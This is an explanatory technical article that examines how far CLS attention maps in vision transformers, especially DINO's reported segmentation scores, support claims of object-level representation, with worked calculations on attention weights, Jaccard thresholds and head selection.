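# Attention maps as evidence of object-level representation in vision transformers

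## What is a CLS attention map, and what would an object-level representation be?

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches, much as a language model processes a sentence as a sequence of words. In each layer, the network computes a set of weights for every element of the sequence, which determine how much information flows to it from each element. The sequence also includes the CLS token (short for "class"), a learned summary vector that doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Its weights over the patches, drawn on top of the image, form a CLS attention map. In many models, the map is brightest on the main object, such as a dog on a lawn. Researchers often present these maps as evidence that a network has learned about objects, sometimes without any labels in its training. Whether the maps support that claim depends on how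 they arise and on what "learned about objects" means.

### From image to tokens

The design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which applied the transformer, until then used mainly for language, to images with as few changes as possible. Cutting an image of height H and width W into squares P pixels on a side gives N = HW/P² patches. ViT-S/16, a common small model, uses 16-pixel patches, so a 224 × 224 pixel image becomes 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.

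Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear projection turns these into a vector of 384 numbers, the patch token. The network adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence, and puts the CLS token at the front. The CLS token has no pixels behind it and starts out the same for every image. The sequence of 197 tokens then passes through 12 layers. (These are the figures that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, give for the model; theirs is the paper that made CLS maps famous.)

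In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately. After each step, a skip connection adds the token's earlier vector back in, so the layer adjusts the vectors rather than replacing them. The final CLS vector usually serves as a summary of the whole image, and a classifier uses it to make a prediction.

Nothing in this architecture marks out an object. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the model no information about two-dimensional layout except by cutting the image into patches and rescaling the position embeddings for images of a new size. The model has to learn even which patches are neighbours during training. Any object structure in the network must therefore be learned as well.

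By the last layer, a patch token contains information from beyond its own 16 × 16 pixels, because eleven earlier layers have mixed it in. In the original models, some attention heads spread their weights over most of the image even in the lowest layers.

### From scores to a drawn map

Each layer of ViT-S/16 runs six attention heads in parallel. From every token a head computes three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

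$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the query, here 64. The dot product is large when query and key point the same way, the division by √64 = 8 keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the softmax makes the weights positive and forces them to sum to one. The head then returns the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Finally the network joins the outputs of the six heads and projects them back to 384 numbers. Queries and keys thus settle where a token reads from, while values settle what it receives. An attention map displays only the weights.

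For a CLS attention map, *i* is the CLS token. A toy image of 32 × 32 pixels could have four patches: sky at the top left, a tree at the top right, a zebra's body at the bottom left and its legs at the bottom right. The second column shows the dot products that one head might produce.

| Token | q·k | q·k ÷ 8 | exp | Weight | Weight without CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.080 | – |
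| Sky | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Tree | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| Zebra's body | 24 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.592 | 0.644 |
| Zebra's legs | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.218 | 0.237 |

The body's dot product is 1.5 times that of the legs, but its weight is 2.7 times as large because the exponential magnifies differences. To draw the map, we drop the CLS token's weight on itself, since that token doesn't correspond to any image patch, and divide the other four weights by their sum, 0.920, so that they add up to one. Each weight then fills a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The two zebra patches cover half of this image and hold 88% of the map's total weight. Attention concentration means that a few patches hold a large share of the weight, as they do here.

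Published maps are made in the same way, with small variations. Facebook's released script for drawing maps from DINO, Caron and colleagues' model, takes the CLS row of the last layer, drops the first entry, enlarges each patch to a square of uniform colour and saves one picture per head. It divides the remaining weights by their sum only when the user wants a thresholded mask. Dividing would not change how the plain heat map looks, because the plotting library by default scales its colours from the smallest weight in the map to the largest.

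Because the colours are scaled to each map's own range, a map that peaks at 2% and one that peaks at 60% can both show a bright spot of the same colour. For comparison, even attention over 196 patches would give each about 0.5%. You also can't see from the picture how much weight went to tokens outside the image. If a CLS token gave 90% of its weight to itself, the remaining 10% would still fill the whole colour range. The script defaults to 480-pixel images with 8-pixel patches, which gives 3,600 squares, compared with 196 for ViT-S/16 at 224 pixels. This finer grid accounts for some of the sharpness of well-known examples.

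### What the training rewards

Four training regimes recur in this literature, and all of them can use the same architecture.

Under label supervision, the network predicts a human-assigned category from the final CLS vector. CLIP instead learns from captions, using 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and a loss that pulls the vectors of a matching image and text together and pushes mismatched ones apart (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2024, *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era*).

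DINO trains without labels or text. A student network receives large and small crops of an image and learns to match a teacher network's output for the large crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. MAE, the masked autoencoder, hides most of the patches and learns to reconstruct their pixels. Its loss is computed on the hidden patches, so it does not directly train the CLS token to summarise the image, whereas the other three objectives act on a summary vector.

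None of these objectives is defined in terms of objects, outlines or counts, but there are reasons to expect that object information would help a network meet them. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, suggest that different crops of a photograph tend to contain the same objects, that an ImageNet label corresponds to the dominant object in the image, and that a phrase such as "the red car" may lead the network to group the car's patches. These are plausible reasons for a network to learn object information, but they don't establish what it actually computes.

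### Three claims behind one picture

A map that lights up the object can appear in support of any of these claims:

- (a) Attention overlaps the foreground. The CLS token's weights fall mostly on the object's patches and little on the background.
- (b) The model groups patches into separate objects. Somewhere inside it there is information that ties the patches of one object together and separates them from those of another.
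- (c) The object's patches determine the output. If they changed, the answer would change; if only the background changed, it would not.

Without other evidence, a CLS map can show only the overlap in (a), and this requires a hand-drawn outline for comparison. Caron and colleagues made that comparison and found a clearly better match for DINO than for a model trained with labels. Papers tend to describe the maps in stronger terms. The caption of the first figure in Caron and colleagues' paper uses the phrase "unsupervised object segmentations", which many readers will take as (b). Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded from their own attention maps that the model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification", which is closer to (c).

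Suppose a photograph shows two zebras standing side by side in dry grass, and the CLS map covers every zebra patch and no grass. The map matches the foreground perfectly, but it is almost no evidence that the model groups patches by animal. It has only one number per patch, and a number that is high on both zebras doesn't show which zebra a patch belongs to. A network that only detected stripes, patch by patch, could produce the same map. A viewer can see two zebras in it because the grass between them appears as a dark gap between two bright areas. If one zebra stepped in front of the other, the two areas would merge.

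*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri et al., 2026) also opens with zebras, and points out that labelling every relevant patch "zebra" is not enough, because each head, torso and leg must also be matched to the right individual. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this grouping object binding. The corresponding distinction in image segmentation is between semantic segmentation, which gives each pixel a class, and instance segmentation, which splits the pixels of one class into individual objects. A foreground map is less informative than either, because it does not indicate the class.

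Even taken together, the maps from a layer's six heads may not show which patches belong to the same animal. Caron and colleagues do show DINO heads that favour different objects or parts, and it would be a start if one head reliably covered the left zebra and another the right. But one head might instead cover both animals' legs and another both animals' backs. Those heads would look just as specialised without separating the two zebras. Evidence for (b) has to come from comparisons between patches, such as whether an ear goes with the same animal's hoof or with the other animal's ear. Li and colleagues and *Objects as Addresses* carry out this kind of test.

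Another photograph, of a train on railway tracks, illustrates the difference between (a) and (c). The map covers the train and the network outputs "locomotive", but the tracks alone might have been enough to produce that output. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that in CLIP, railway tracks strongly elicit "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the actual object has nothing to do with trains.

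This also happens in models other than CLIP. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on images from nine broad classes with the objects removed. The classifiers still got about 40–50% of test images right, compared with 11% for guessing. In one example, a standard network labels a picture "insect" from the background alone, but mislabels some versions that keep the insect and replace the background.

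More recently, Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted cut-out objects onto new backgrounds and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on them, including vision transformers. Li used half of the classifiers to choose the most harmful assignment of eight backgrounds to eight kinds of object. Of the other 20, 14 coped with pasting itself, and their mean accuracy on new photographs was 50.3% with random assignments and 43.7% with the harmful one. Airplanes were affected most. In the classifiers used to choose the assignment, accuracy on airplanes was 51 percentage points lower in front of a building than on plain grey, and 4 points lower in front of clouds.

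These experiments show that outputs depend on backgrounds. They did not record where attention fell, so they cannot show on their own that an output can depend on the background even when the attention map covers only the object. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to showing this by comparing two kinds of masking. The task is to identify which of 200 species a bird belongs to, and a mask from supervised segmentation marks the bird. With late masking, the network processes the whole photograph and the mask then discards all deep features outside the bird, which is roughly what an ideal attention map would do. With early masking, the background never enters the network.

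With late masking, accuracy fell about 16 points, from 90.7% on ordinary photographs to 74.8% when the birds appeared on misleading backgrounds. With early masking, it fell less than 3 points, from 91.4% to 88.8%. The likely explanation is the mixing between layers described above. By the time the late mask applies, the vectors at the bird's location already carry information about the water or trees behind it. The mask substitutes a perfect outline of the bird for a learned CLS map, which is the most favourable case for attention. If even a perfect outline at the end of the network doesn't prevent the background from affecting the answer, a bright patch on the bird in an ordinary attention map can hardly guarantee that the background had no effect.

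### The strong reading: one vector per object

Some researchers use "object-centric" to mean more than grouping. Object-centric learning aims to encode each object in its own representation, so that a scene with two zebras yields two zebra vectors that later computation can use separately. The standard method is Slot Attention, introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020).

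Slot Attention starts with a small set of vectors, called slots, drawn at random from one shared distribution. The slots supply the queries, and the image features supply the keys and values. The softmax runs over the slots, so each image feature divides a total weight of one among them, and a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, a feature gives 88% of its weight to the first slot and 12% to the second. In a vision transformer, the softmax runs over the patches instead, so each query divides its weight independently, and two queries can both put nearly all of it on the same patch. A small recurrent network then updates each slot using the weighted mean of the values assigned to it. Locatello and colleagues ran three rounds of this process.

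In the unsupervised version, a decoder turns each slot separately into an image and a mask. A second softmax divides each pixel among the slots' masks, and the masked images add up to a reconstruction of the input. Training minimises the reconstruction error and uses no object labels. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, the resulting grouping scored 98.8 for agreement with the true objects, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The score excludes background pixels. A baseline that kept the slots but replaced the competition between them with an ordinary feed-forward network scored 60.4.

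*QASA* (2026) reports that a later system called DINOSAUR extended the method from rendered solids to real images by having the slots reconstruct the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels. However, *Objects as Addresses* cites ambiguity between identical objects as a known limitation of one recent slot model.

A CLS map cannot meet this standard because it comes from a single query per head, assigns no patch exclusively to anything, and feeds one summary vector for the whole image. The network may still group patches in the weaker sense of (b), where an object's patches share information that distinguishes them from its neighbour's patches, without any slot to collect them. "Object-level representation" has this weaker sense here. A network could contain this information even if its CLS map looks poor, or lack it even if the map traces the object exactly.

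## What did the DINO paper measure when it said attention segments objects?

DINO's attention maps attracted interest because they resembled object outlines even though the model was trained without labels. Caron and colleagues also reported an overlap score for the maps on a standard set of photographs, and later papers often cite that score as evidence that DINO's attention segments objects. How well the score supports that claim depends on what the CLS token is trained to do and which kinds of map score highly.

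### How DINO trains

The student and the teacher are vision transformers with the same design. In each, a small extra network called the projection head turns the final CLS vector into 65,536 scores. The scores work like categories with no assigned meaning, and training only requires the two networks to agree on them.

The training program cuts random crops from every image. Two global crops each show a large part of the image at 224 × 224 pixels, and several local crops each show a small part at 96 × 96. In Caron and colleagues' tests, the best results came when global crops covered more than about 30% of the image's area and local crops covered less. The program also shifts the colours and blurs some crops so that the networks can't match them by exact pixel values.

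The student processes every crop and the teacher only the global ones. A softmax turns each network's scores into probabilities, and the student's weights change to minimise

$$-\sum_{u}\,\sum_{w \neq u}\,\sum_{k} P_t^k(u)\,\log P_s^k(w)$$

Here *u* ranges over the two global crops and *w* over every other crop of the image. The teacher assigns probability $P_t^k(u)$ to category *k* for crop *u*, and the student assigns it probability $P_s^k(w)$ for crop *w*. The loss is small when the student predicts, from one crop, the teacher's output for another. With ten local crops, there are 2 × 11 = 22 comparisons per image.

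Gradient descent updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1, so at the start each step moves the teacher's weights 0.4% of the way toward the student's. When the teacher was instead a plain copy of the student, the features classified 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly, which is chance for 1,000 classes, compared with 72.8% for the running average.

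The loss also has a useless solution, in which both networks give the same output for every image. DINO avoids it with two operations on the teacher's scores. Centring subtracts their running average, which stops one category from getting the highest score for every image. Centring alone, though, pushes the teacher towards spreading its probability evenly over all categories, which is just as uninformative. Sharpening counteracts this by dividing the scores by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax. With only two categories, scored 0.3 and 0.2, an ordinary softmax would give 52% and 48%. At the teacher's starting temperature of 0.04, it gives 92% and 8%. Training collapsed when Caron and colleagues left out either operation.

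The loss is computed from the CLS vector alone, so patch tokens receive a training signal only because the CLS token attends to them, directly or through other tokens.

### Why matching crops might favour the main object

Two crops of a photo of a dog on a lawn might show the dog's head against a hedge and its back with some grass. To predict the teacher's output for one crop from the other, the student needs something the crops share, which is more often the dog than any particular piece of background. A CLS token that attends mainly to dog patches would then help with this prediction.

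*Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) observes that DINO's attention concentrates on the foreground even when the query comes from a background patch, and suggests that this is "probably" because the main object is what mainly stays the same across views. Training on ImageNet would help, because its pictures usually show a single object near the centre, and *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) points out that random crops of such pictures nearly always include part of that object.

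A calculation by Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, shows how such an advantage could turn into attention. Let $\pi_i$ be the CLS token's weight on patch *i*, $v_i$ the patch's value, *z* the weighted sum that the CLS token receives, and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to *z*. Gradient descent then pushes the patch's attention score in the direction

$$-\pi_i \,\langle g,\, v_i - z\rangle$$

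The score rises if reading more from that patch would lower the loss. It changes faster the more attention the patch already has, so an early lead can grow. The gradient that reaches the patch's value is $\pi_i g$, which is also proportional to the attention. In a trained model of the later DINOv2 type, Dai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.925 between a patch's attention and the size of the gradient it received from the image-level loss. But nothing in the derivation refers to objects, so any patch that helps to match crops would gain attention this way, whether it shows a dog or a brick wall.

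Yeom, Simon and colleagues (2026) argue in *VINO* that in footage filmed while walking through a city, façades and pavements persist from frame to frame as reliably as people and objects do, and that attention can drift towards high-contrast background texture. If they are right, attention's preference for objects comes partly from the training photographs and not only from the training objective.

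Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, retrained DINO-style models with different kinds of crops and tested the patch tokens rather than the attention maps. For each marked point on an object, such as an animal's ear, they found the most similar patch in a photograph of another object of the same kind and counted how often that patch lay close to the corresponding point.

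| Views that the model learned to match | Points matched (%) |
|---|---|
| Two global and eight local crops of one image | 32.0 |
| Two global crops of one image | 31.2 |
| One crop with altered colours | 20.1 |
| One global and eight local crops of one image | 10.6 |
| Crops from two images of the same class | 7.3 |

Local crops add almost nothing to this ability, while two large crops with different framing are essential. That fits the idea that the network learns from what stays the same when the framing changes. The last row fits less well, because the matching almost disappeared when the two views were photographs of different dogs. Those photographs share a kind of object and differ in their backgrounds, so they should be ideal if training simply kept the object and discarded the rest. The views apparently have to share the same individual scene, including the background.

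Crop matching also can't be the only way to get object-like maps, since *Teaching Matters* (2022) found comparable ones in MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches.

### The test on PASCAL VOC12

Caron and colleagues scored the maps on the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn object masks. They turned a head's CLS map into a mask by keeping the highest-weighted patches until these held 60% of the total weight. Then they computed the Jaccard score, which is the area shared by this mask and the hand-drawn one divided by the area covered by either. They did the same for a network trained with labels and for an untrained one with random weights. In the table, a perfect match would score 100.

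| Weights | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Supervised | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

DINO's lead over the supervised network is large at both patch sizes. The supervised ViT-S/8 scores less than two points higher than an untrained network. Smaller patches don't raise any of the scores, even though they make the attention maps look much sharper.

The effect seems to come from crop matching in general rather than DINO's particular recipe. In the paper's appendix, a DINO trained without local crops scores 45.1, while three other self-supervised methods that match views of an image score slightly higher: MoCo-v2 (46.3), SwAV (46.8) and BYOL (47.8). BYOL scores highest of these, but a linear classifier on its features reached only 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.0% for DINO.

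The appendix repeats the ViT-S/16 scores for random, supervised and DINO weights but gives the threshold as 80% of the attention instead of 60%. One of the two percentages must be an error. Later work, including *Teaching Matters*, uses 60%.

The paper also gives little detail on how it got one score from six heads; its example pictures show the best head for each model. A public script by other programmers, *evaluate_segmentation.py*, runs the same kind of test and picks the best head separately for each class in each image. It compares the map with one mask per class, so two horses side by side count as a single target, and a map can't score higher for telling them apart in a test built this way.

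### What the score rewards

Suppose the object covers a share *f* of the image, the attention mask covers a share *m*, and the two overlap on a share *o*. The Jaccard score is

$$J = \frac{o}{f + m - o}$$

A network with random weights spreads its attention almost evenly; *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) describes such a network as attending uniformly over all tokens. With even attention, 60% of the weight takes up about 60% of the patches, which fall more or less anywhere in the image. If the object covers a quarter of the image, the expected overlap is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, and the score is 0.15 / (0.25 + 0.60 − 0.15) = 0.21. A map with no information would therefore score roughly 21 on the table's scale, close to the 22.0 and 21.8 reported there. This baseline rises with the size of the object, from 0.09 for one that covers a tenth of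 the image to 0.38 for one that covers half.

Here are four maps for the same object, again covering a quarter of the image:

| CLS attention | Size of mask | Overlap with object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the whole image | 60% | 15% | 0.21 |
| 60% of the weight on a few patches inside the object | 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| All of the weight, evenly, on the object | 15% | 15% | 0.60 |
| 60% evenly on the object, 40% evenly on the background | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |

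The map in the second row is highly concentrated, and every patch in its mask lies on the object, but it scores slightly worse than a map with no information because the mask misses four fifths of the object. The third map puts no attention on the background and still loses 0.40, because the threshold cuts off two fifths of the object's patches. The map that puts 40% of its attention on the background gets a perfect score. The toy zebra picture from the previous section, where the animal's two patches held 88% of the weight, would get only 0.50, because the body alone holds 64%, which is enough to reach the threshold, and the legs drop out of the mask.

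So the score measures how well the area of the top 60% matches the area of the object, rather than concentration as such. To measure concentration on the object, one could add up the weight inside the hand-drawn outline.

Maps like the one in the second row may well occur. Dai and colleagues report that the CLS token in their DINOv2-type model attended strongly to a few telling spots, such as a cat's eyes and mouth, rather than the whole animal. In a heat map, these spots look convincingly like attention to the cat.

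This makes the supervised network's low scores hard to interpret. Caron and colleagues conclude that a supervised vision transformer "does not attend well to objects in presence of clutter", and their example masks are meant to show this. But a score of 27 could come from attention scattered over the background or from attention fixed on a quarter of the object, such as the face that identifies an animal's breed. DINO's 46 is also ambiguous, because a mask gets that score if it covers 46% of the object and no background, or if it covers the whole object plus an area of background slightly larger than the object.

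### The video test on patch tokens

The same paper includes a test that doesn't use attention maps. In the DAVIS-2017 video benchmark, a model is given outlines of the objects in the first frame and has to track them through the rest. Caron and colleagues did this without further training, by comparing the final patch tokens of successive frames. Each patch in a new frame takes the object label of the patches it most resembles in earlier frames. The benchmark's main score averages region overlap and contour accuracy.

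| Model | Main score | Region overlap | Contour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S/8 | 66.0 | 63.9 | 68.1 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 73.1 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 63.4 |

With 8-pixel patches, DINO leads the supervised network by 3.9 points, compared with 21.0 points in the map test. The region part is more comparable to the map test because it also measures the overlap between masks, and DINO leads by 2.7 points on that part. Patch size matters more than the training regime in this test, since the supervised network with small patches beats DINO with large ones.

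The two tests use different images and tasks, and the paper gives no DAVIS score for random weights, so the gaps can't be compared directly. Following an object from frame to frame is also easier than finding it, because a patch mostly needs to resemble itself a moment earlier, and colour and texture help with that. Still, the supervised ViT-S/8's map scored barely above an untrained network's, while its patch tokens could be used to track object outlines through a video almost as well as DINO's. A poor CLS map is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks information about where objects are.

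### What the paper claimed and what others made of it

The abstract of the DINO paper is fairly careful. It claims that self-supervised features contain explicit information about an image's segmentation, and that this "does not emerge as clearly" with supervised transformers. Beside the VOC12 scores, Caron and colleagues note that the maps are smooth and weren't optimised to produce a mask. They also note that self-supervised convolutional networks contain segmentation information, though extracting it takes special methods. The paper makes stronger claims elsewhere. The introduction lists scene layout among the properties that don't emerge with supervised transformers, without the qualifier "as clearly", and a caption in the appendix says the network can "separate objects". The pictures above that caption show attention from chosen points in the image, which the VOC12 scores don't test.

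Facebook AI made stronger claims than the paper in its announcement, *Advancing the state of the art in computer vision with self-supervised Transformers* (2021). It said that the model can "discover and segment objects" with no supervision, and that segmentation requires an AI to "truly understand what is in an image". The accompanying videos show attention maps from selected heads.

Some later summaries omit the qualifications. Zhou and colleagues write in their survey that segmentation knowledge emerges in DINO but does not appear explicitly in supervised transformers. They also describe the mask as an average over all heads, whereas the DINO paper's example pictures show the best head. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) repeats the figures 45.9 and 27.3 as semantic segmentation results, although a thresholded CLS map has no classes.

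*The Inductive Bottleneck* (2025) draws the strongest conclusion from DINO's maps, that the network "structurally isolates" objects from the background. The VOC12 test can't support this claim about how the network organises information, because it measures only how well the CLS token's attention overlaps with the foreground, not what the patch tokens contain. A network could score well even if every token on the object contained background information, as happened in the bird experiment with late masking.

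Caron, DINO's lead author, later reported with Houlsby and Schmid (2024) that models with more salient attention maps were not better at segmentation after fine-tuning. This result came from preliminary experiments described in *Location-Aware Self-Supervised Transformers for Semantic Segmentation*, which still credits DINO with showing that masks emerge from attention. The three researchers suspect that training on whole-image summaries does too little to make a network learn how the parts of a scene are arranged.

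## How far does the result depend on which head, layer and image is shown?

A ViT-S/16 produces 72 CLS maps for each photograph, one for each of six heads in twelve layers. Published figures show a few of these maps, and published scores reduce them to one number per image. Researchers choose which head and layer to use, how to turn weights into a mask, and which photographs to include. Some of these choices can change the Jaccard score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.1 or more for the same network.

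### The missing head rule in DINO's table

The example masks in the DINO paper show each model's best head, and Caron and colleagues write that the scores below compare "these masks" with the hand-drawn ones. Taken literally, this means the scores also come from best heads, but the paper does not give the rule for choosing them. Caron and colleagues might have picked one head for the whole dataset or a different one for each photograph, and they might have used the hand-drawn masks to pick it. Facebook's drawing script doesn't settle this, because it doesn't choose among the heads.

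Later researchers have filled the gap in different ways. *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (2022) describes the DINO protocol as thresholding every head and keeping the one that best matches the hand-drawn mask. *Skip-Attention* (2023) also reports following DINO, but averages the heads first. *evaluate_segmentation.py* is the most selective, using the correct mask to pick the best head separately for each class in each image. The script has a setting for a "shape token", an extra token that Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues trained to respond to shape rather than texture in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), so it probably reproduces their scoring method.

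### What picking the best head adds

Suppose that a layer's heads are all equally good. On any image, each head's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10. The expected score of the best of *n* heads is then

$$0.30 + 0.10\,c_n$$

where $c_n$ is the expected largest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.27 for six heads and 1.63 for twelve. The best of six therefore scores about 0.43 and the best of twelve about 0.46, although the average head still scores 0.30. ViT-B, the next larger model in the DINO paper, has twelve heads per layer. Under this rule it would beat ViT-S by 0.03 even if its heads were no better.

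Real heads are not independent. Some photographs are easy, and most heads will do well on them. If every pair of heads has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

$$0.30 + 0.10\,c_n\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

because only the part of the variation that the heads don't share gives the choice anything to work with.

| Correlation between heads | Best of 6 | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
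| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Most of the bonus remains even at a correlation of 0.5. Some evidence suggests that the correlation is substantial. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) describes the heads of DINOv2, DINO's successor, as often too similar to one another, but also finds that different heads respond to different content. The paper doesn't report how the heads' overlap scores correlate.

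Choosing a head separately for each image can raise the score much more than choosing one head for the whole set. The PASCAL VOC12 validation set has 1,449 photographs. In the independent case, a head's average over all of them varies by only 0.10/√1449 ≈ 0.003, so choosing one head for the whole set would raise the expected score from 0.300 to 0.303. Choosing again for each photograph raises it to 0.43. If one head really is better than the others, a single choice will usually find it, which is a legitimate discovery about the network.

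Choosing the best head for each image can also be informative. One head might follow animals and another vehicles, so that some head in the layer matches the object in every photograph. But finding that head requires the hand-drawn mask, because a viewer couldn't tell from the six maps alone which to trust. A best-per-image score therefore measures whether any head happens to match the object, which is a weaker property than attention that reliably picks it out.

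The bonus from picking the best head doesn't cancel out when two networks go through the same procedure, because it grows with the spread among the heads. In an untrained network with almost even attention, the 60% masks would be more or less random scatters of patches. For an object covering a quarter of a 196-patch image, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so taking the best of six heads would raise the score from 0.21 to only about 0.25. A trained network with more varied heads gains more from the same rule.

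Some of DINO's 18.6-point lead over the supervised ViT-S/16 would probably remain under any reasonable rule for choosing heads. If the two networks' heads were equally good on average, and the heads were independent, the standard deviation among DINO's heads would have to be about 0.15 larger than among the supervised network's to explain the whole lead, which is a big difference. Average-head scores would show how much of the lead remains, but the paper doesn't give them.

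### One head, all heads or the average

Averaging the heads avoids having to choose one, but it changes what the map shows. If two heads each spread their weight evenly over a different half of an object, the 60% threshold gives each head a mask that covers 30% of the object and scores 0.30. Their average spreads the weight evenly over the whole object, so its mask scores 0.60.

Averaging the heads can also give a low score when one of them picks out the object well. Suppose that an object covers a quarter of the image, one head attends evenly to the object and the other five attend evenly to the background. The first head scores 0.60 and the others score zero, so a good score for the best head doesn't show that the others are good. In the average, each background patch gets more weight than each object patch, so the mask contains none of the object and the score is zero.

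Nozawa and colleagues show the same thing with a real photograph of donuts in front of a box. They retrained a DINOv2-type model with two additional losses that encourage heads to attend to different regions. In the retrained network, four of the sixteen heads each attend mainly to donuts, while another attends to the box and avoids the donuts. A figure with only one of these heads could suggest that the network picks out donuts or that it ignores them, depending on the head. Nozawa and colleagues print all sixteen maps and their average, so readers can see how the heads differ.

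An average over heads also depends on whether researchers drop the CLS token's weight on itself before or after averaging. Suppose one head gives 90% of its weight to the CLS token and 10% to the object, and a second head gives all its weight to the background. If we average the raw weights and then drop the CLS weight, the object gets about 9% of the weight on the image. If we drop the CLS weight first and rescale each head's patch weights to sum to one, the object gets 50%. A paper that shows an average should state which order it used.

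An unweighted average also counts every head equally, regardless of how much each one matters to the network. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, set one head's attention to zero at a time and measured the effect on the predicted probabilities and on the layer's own output. The heads differed in importance, and removing one could change its layer's output considerably with little effect on the final probabilities, apparently because later heads compensated. Some heads followed the target object, while others had the same pattern for every image, such as each patch attending to itself. A single attractive map might therefore come from a head that hardly affects the prediction.

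### A head chosen by eye

Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026) always show Head 0 in *When Geometry Aligns*. They explain in an appendix that they found this head convenient for illustration because, in a preliminary inspection, it had shown "strong and compact activation on foreground objects", with stable locations across inputs and little attention scattered over the background.

They take the patch tokens at the fifth block of a ViT-B/16, flip them left to right and run the rest of the network. The resulting attention map still falls on the same parts of the object, but in the mirrored position. They conclude that the flip changes where attention goes without disrupting its "semantic focus", and they limit this conclusion to the head they selected.

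Because the comparison is between a head and itself, the mirrored position of its attention doesn't depend much on choosing a head with compact attention to objects. The preserved focus does depend on that choice, because a head with the same pattern for every image may have no such focus to preserve. This head was chosen because its attention falls on objects, so the figures can't show that attention in ViT-B/16 generally does.

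Faramarzi and colleagues disclosed the rule, which the DINO paper does not do for its table, and they used the same head for every picture. They could easily have repeated the comparison for all twelve heads in the block. They were stricter with their generated pictures, drawing the cats and dogs in the sample figure at random from 105,000 images.

The order of attention heads is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the matching parts of the projection that combines them, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Head 0 in one trained network therefore has no special relation to Head 0 in another, and showing the same head number for two models doesn't make the comparison fair.

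### Layer, threshold and grid

Faramarzi and colleagues' maps come from the middle of the network, while DINO's come from the end, and the choice of layer can also affect the result. *Teaching Matters* scored the best head in every layer against hand-drawn masks and found that the overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all the networks it tested. In later layers, the networks trained with labels or captions had much worse maps than the self-supervised ones, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. Comparing only last-layer maps would therefore exaggerate the difference between the networks. Reporting scores for every layer would avoid this, but reporting only the highest would raise the score simply by choosing from more heads. In the example with independent heads, the best of all 144 heads in a ViT-B would be expected to score about 0.56 on an image, compared with 0.46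 for the best of twelve.

Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking. The table below compares three maps from the previous section as the mask keeps different shares of the attention. The object again covers a quarter of the image. The last column keeps every patch with above-average weight, the rule that Nozawa and colleagues applied to their averaged maps.

| CLS attention | Keep 60% | Keep 80% | Keep 90% | Above average |
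|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, evenly, on the object | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 60% evenly on the object, 40% evenly on the background | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Even over the whole image | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | – |

The map with background attention scores much higher than the map without it at a 60% threshold, but lower by about the same margin at 80%. The above-average rule does not distinguish between them. The baseline score for evenly spread attention hardly changes with the threshold, so similar baselines in two papers don't show that they used the same one.

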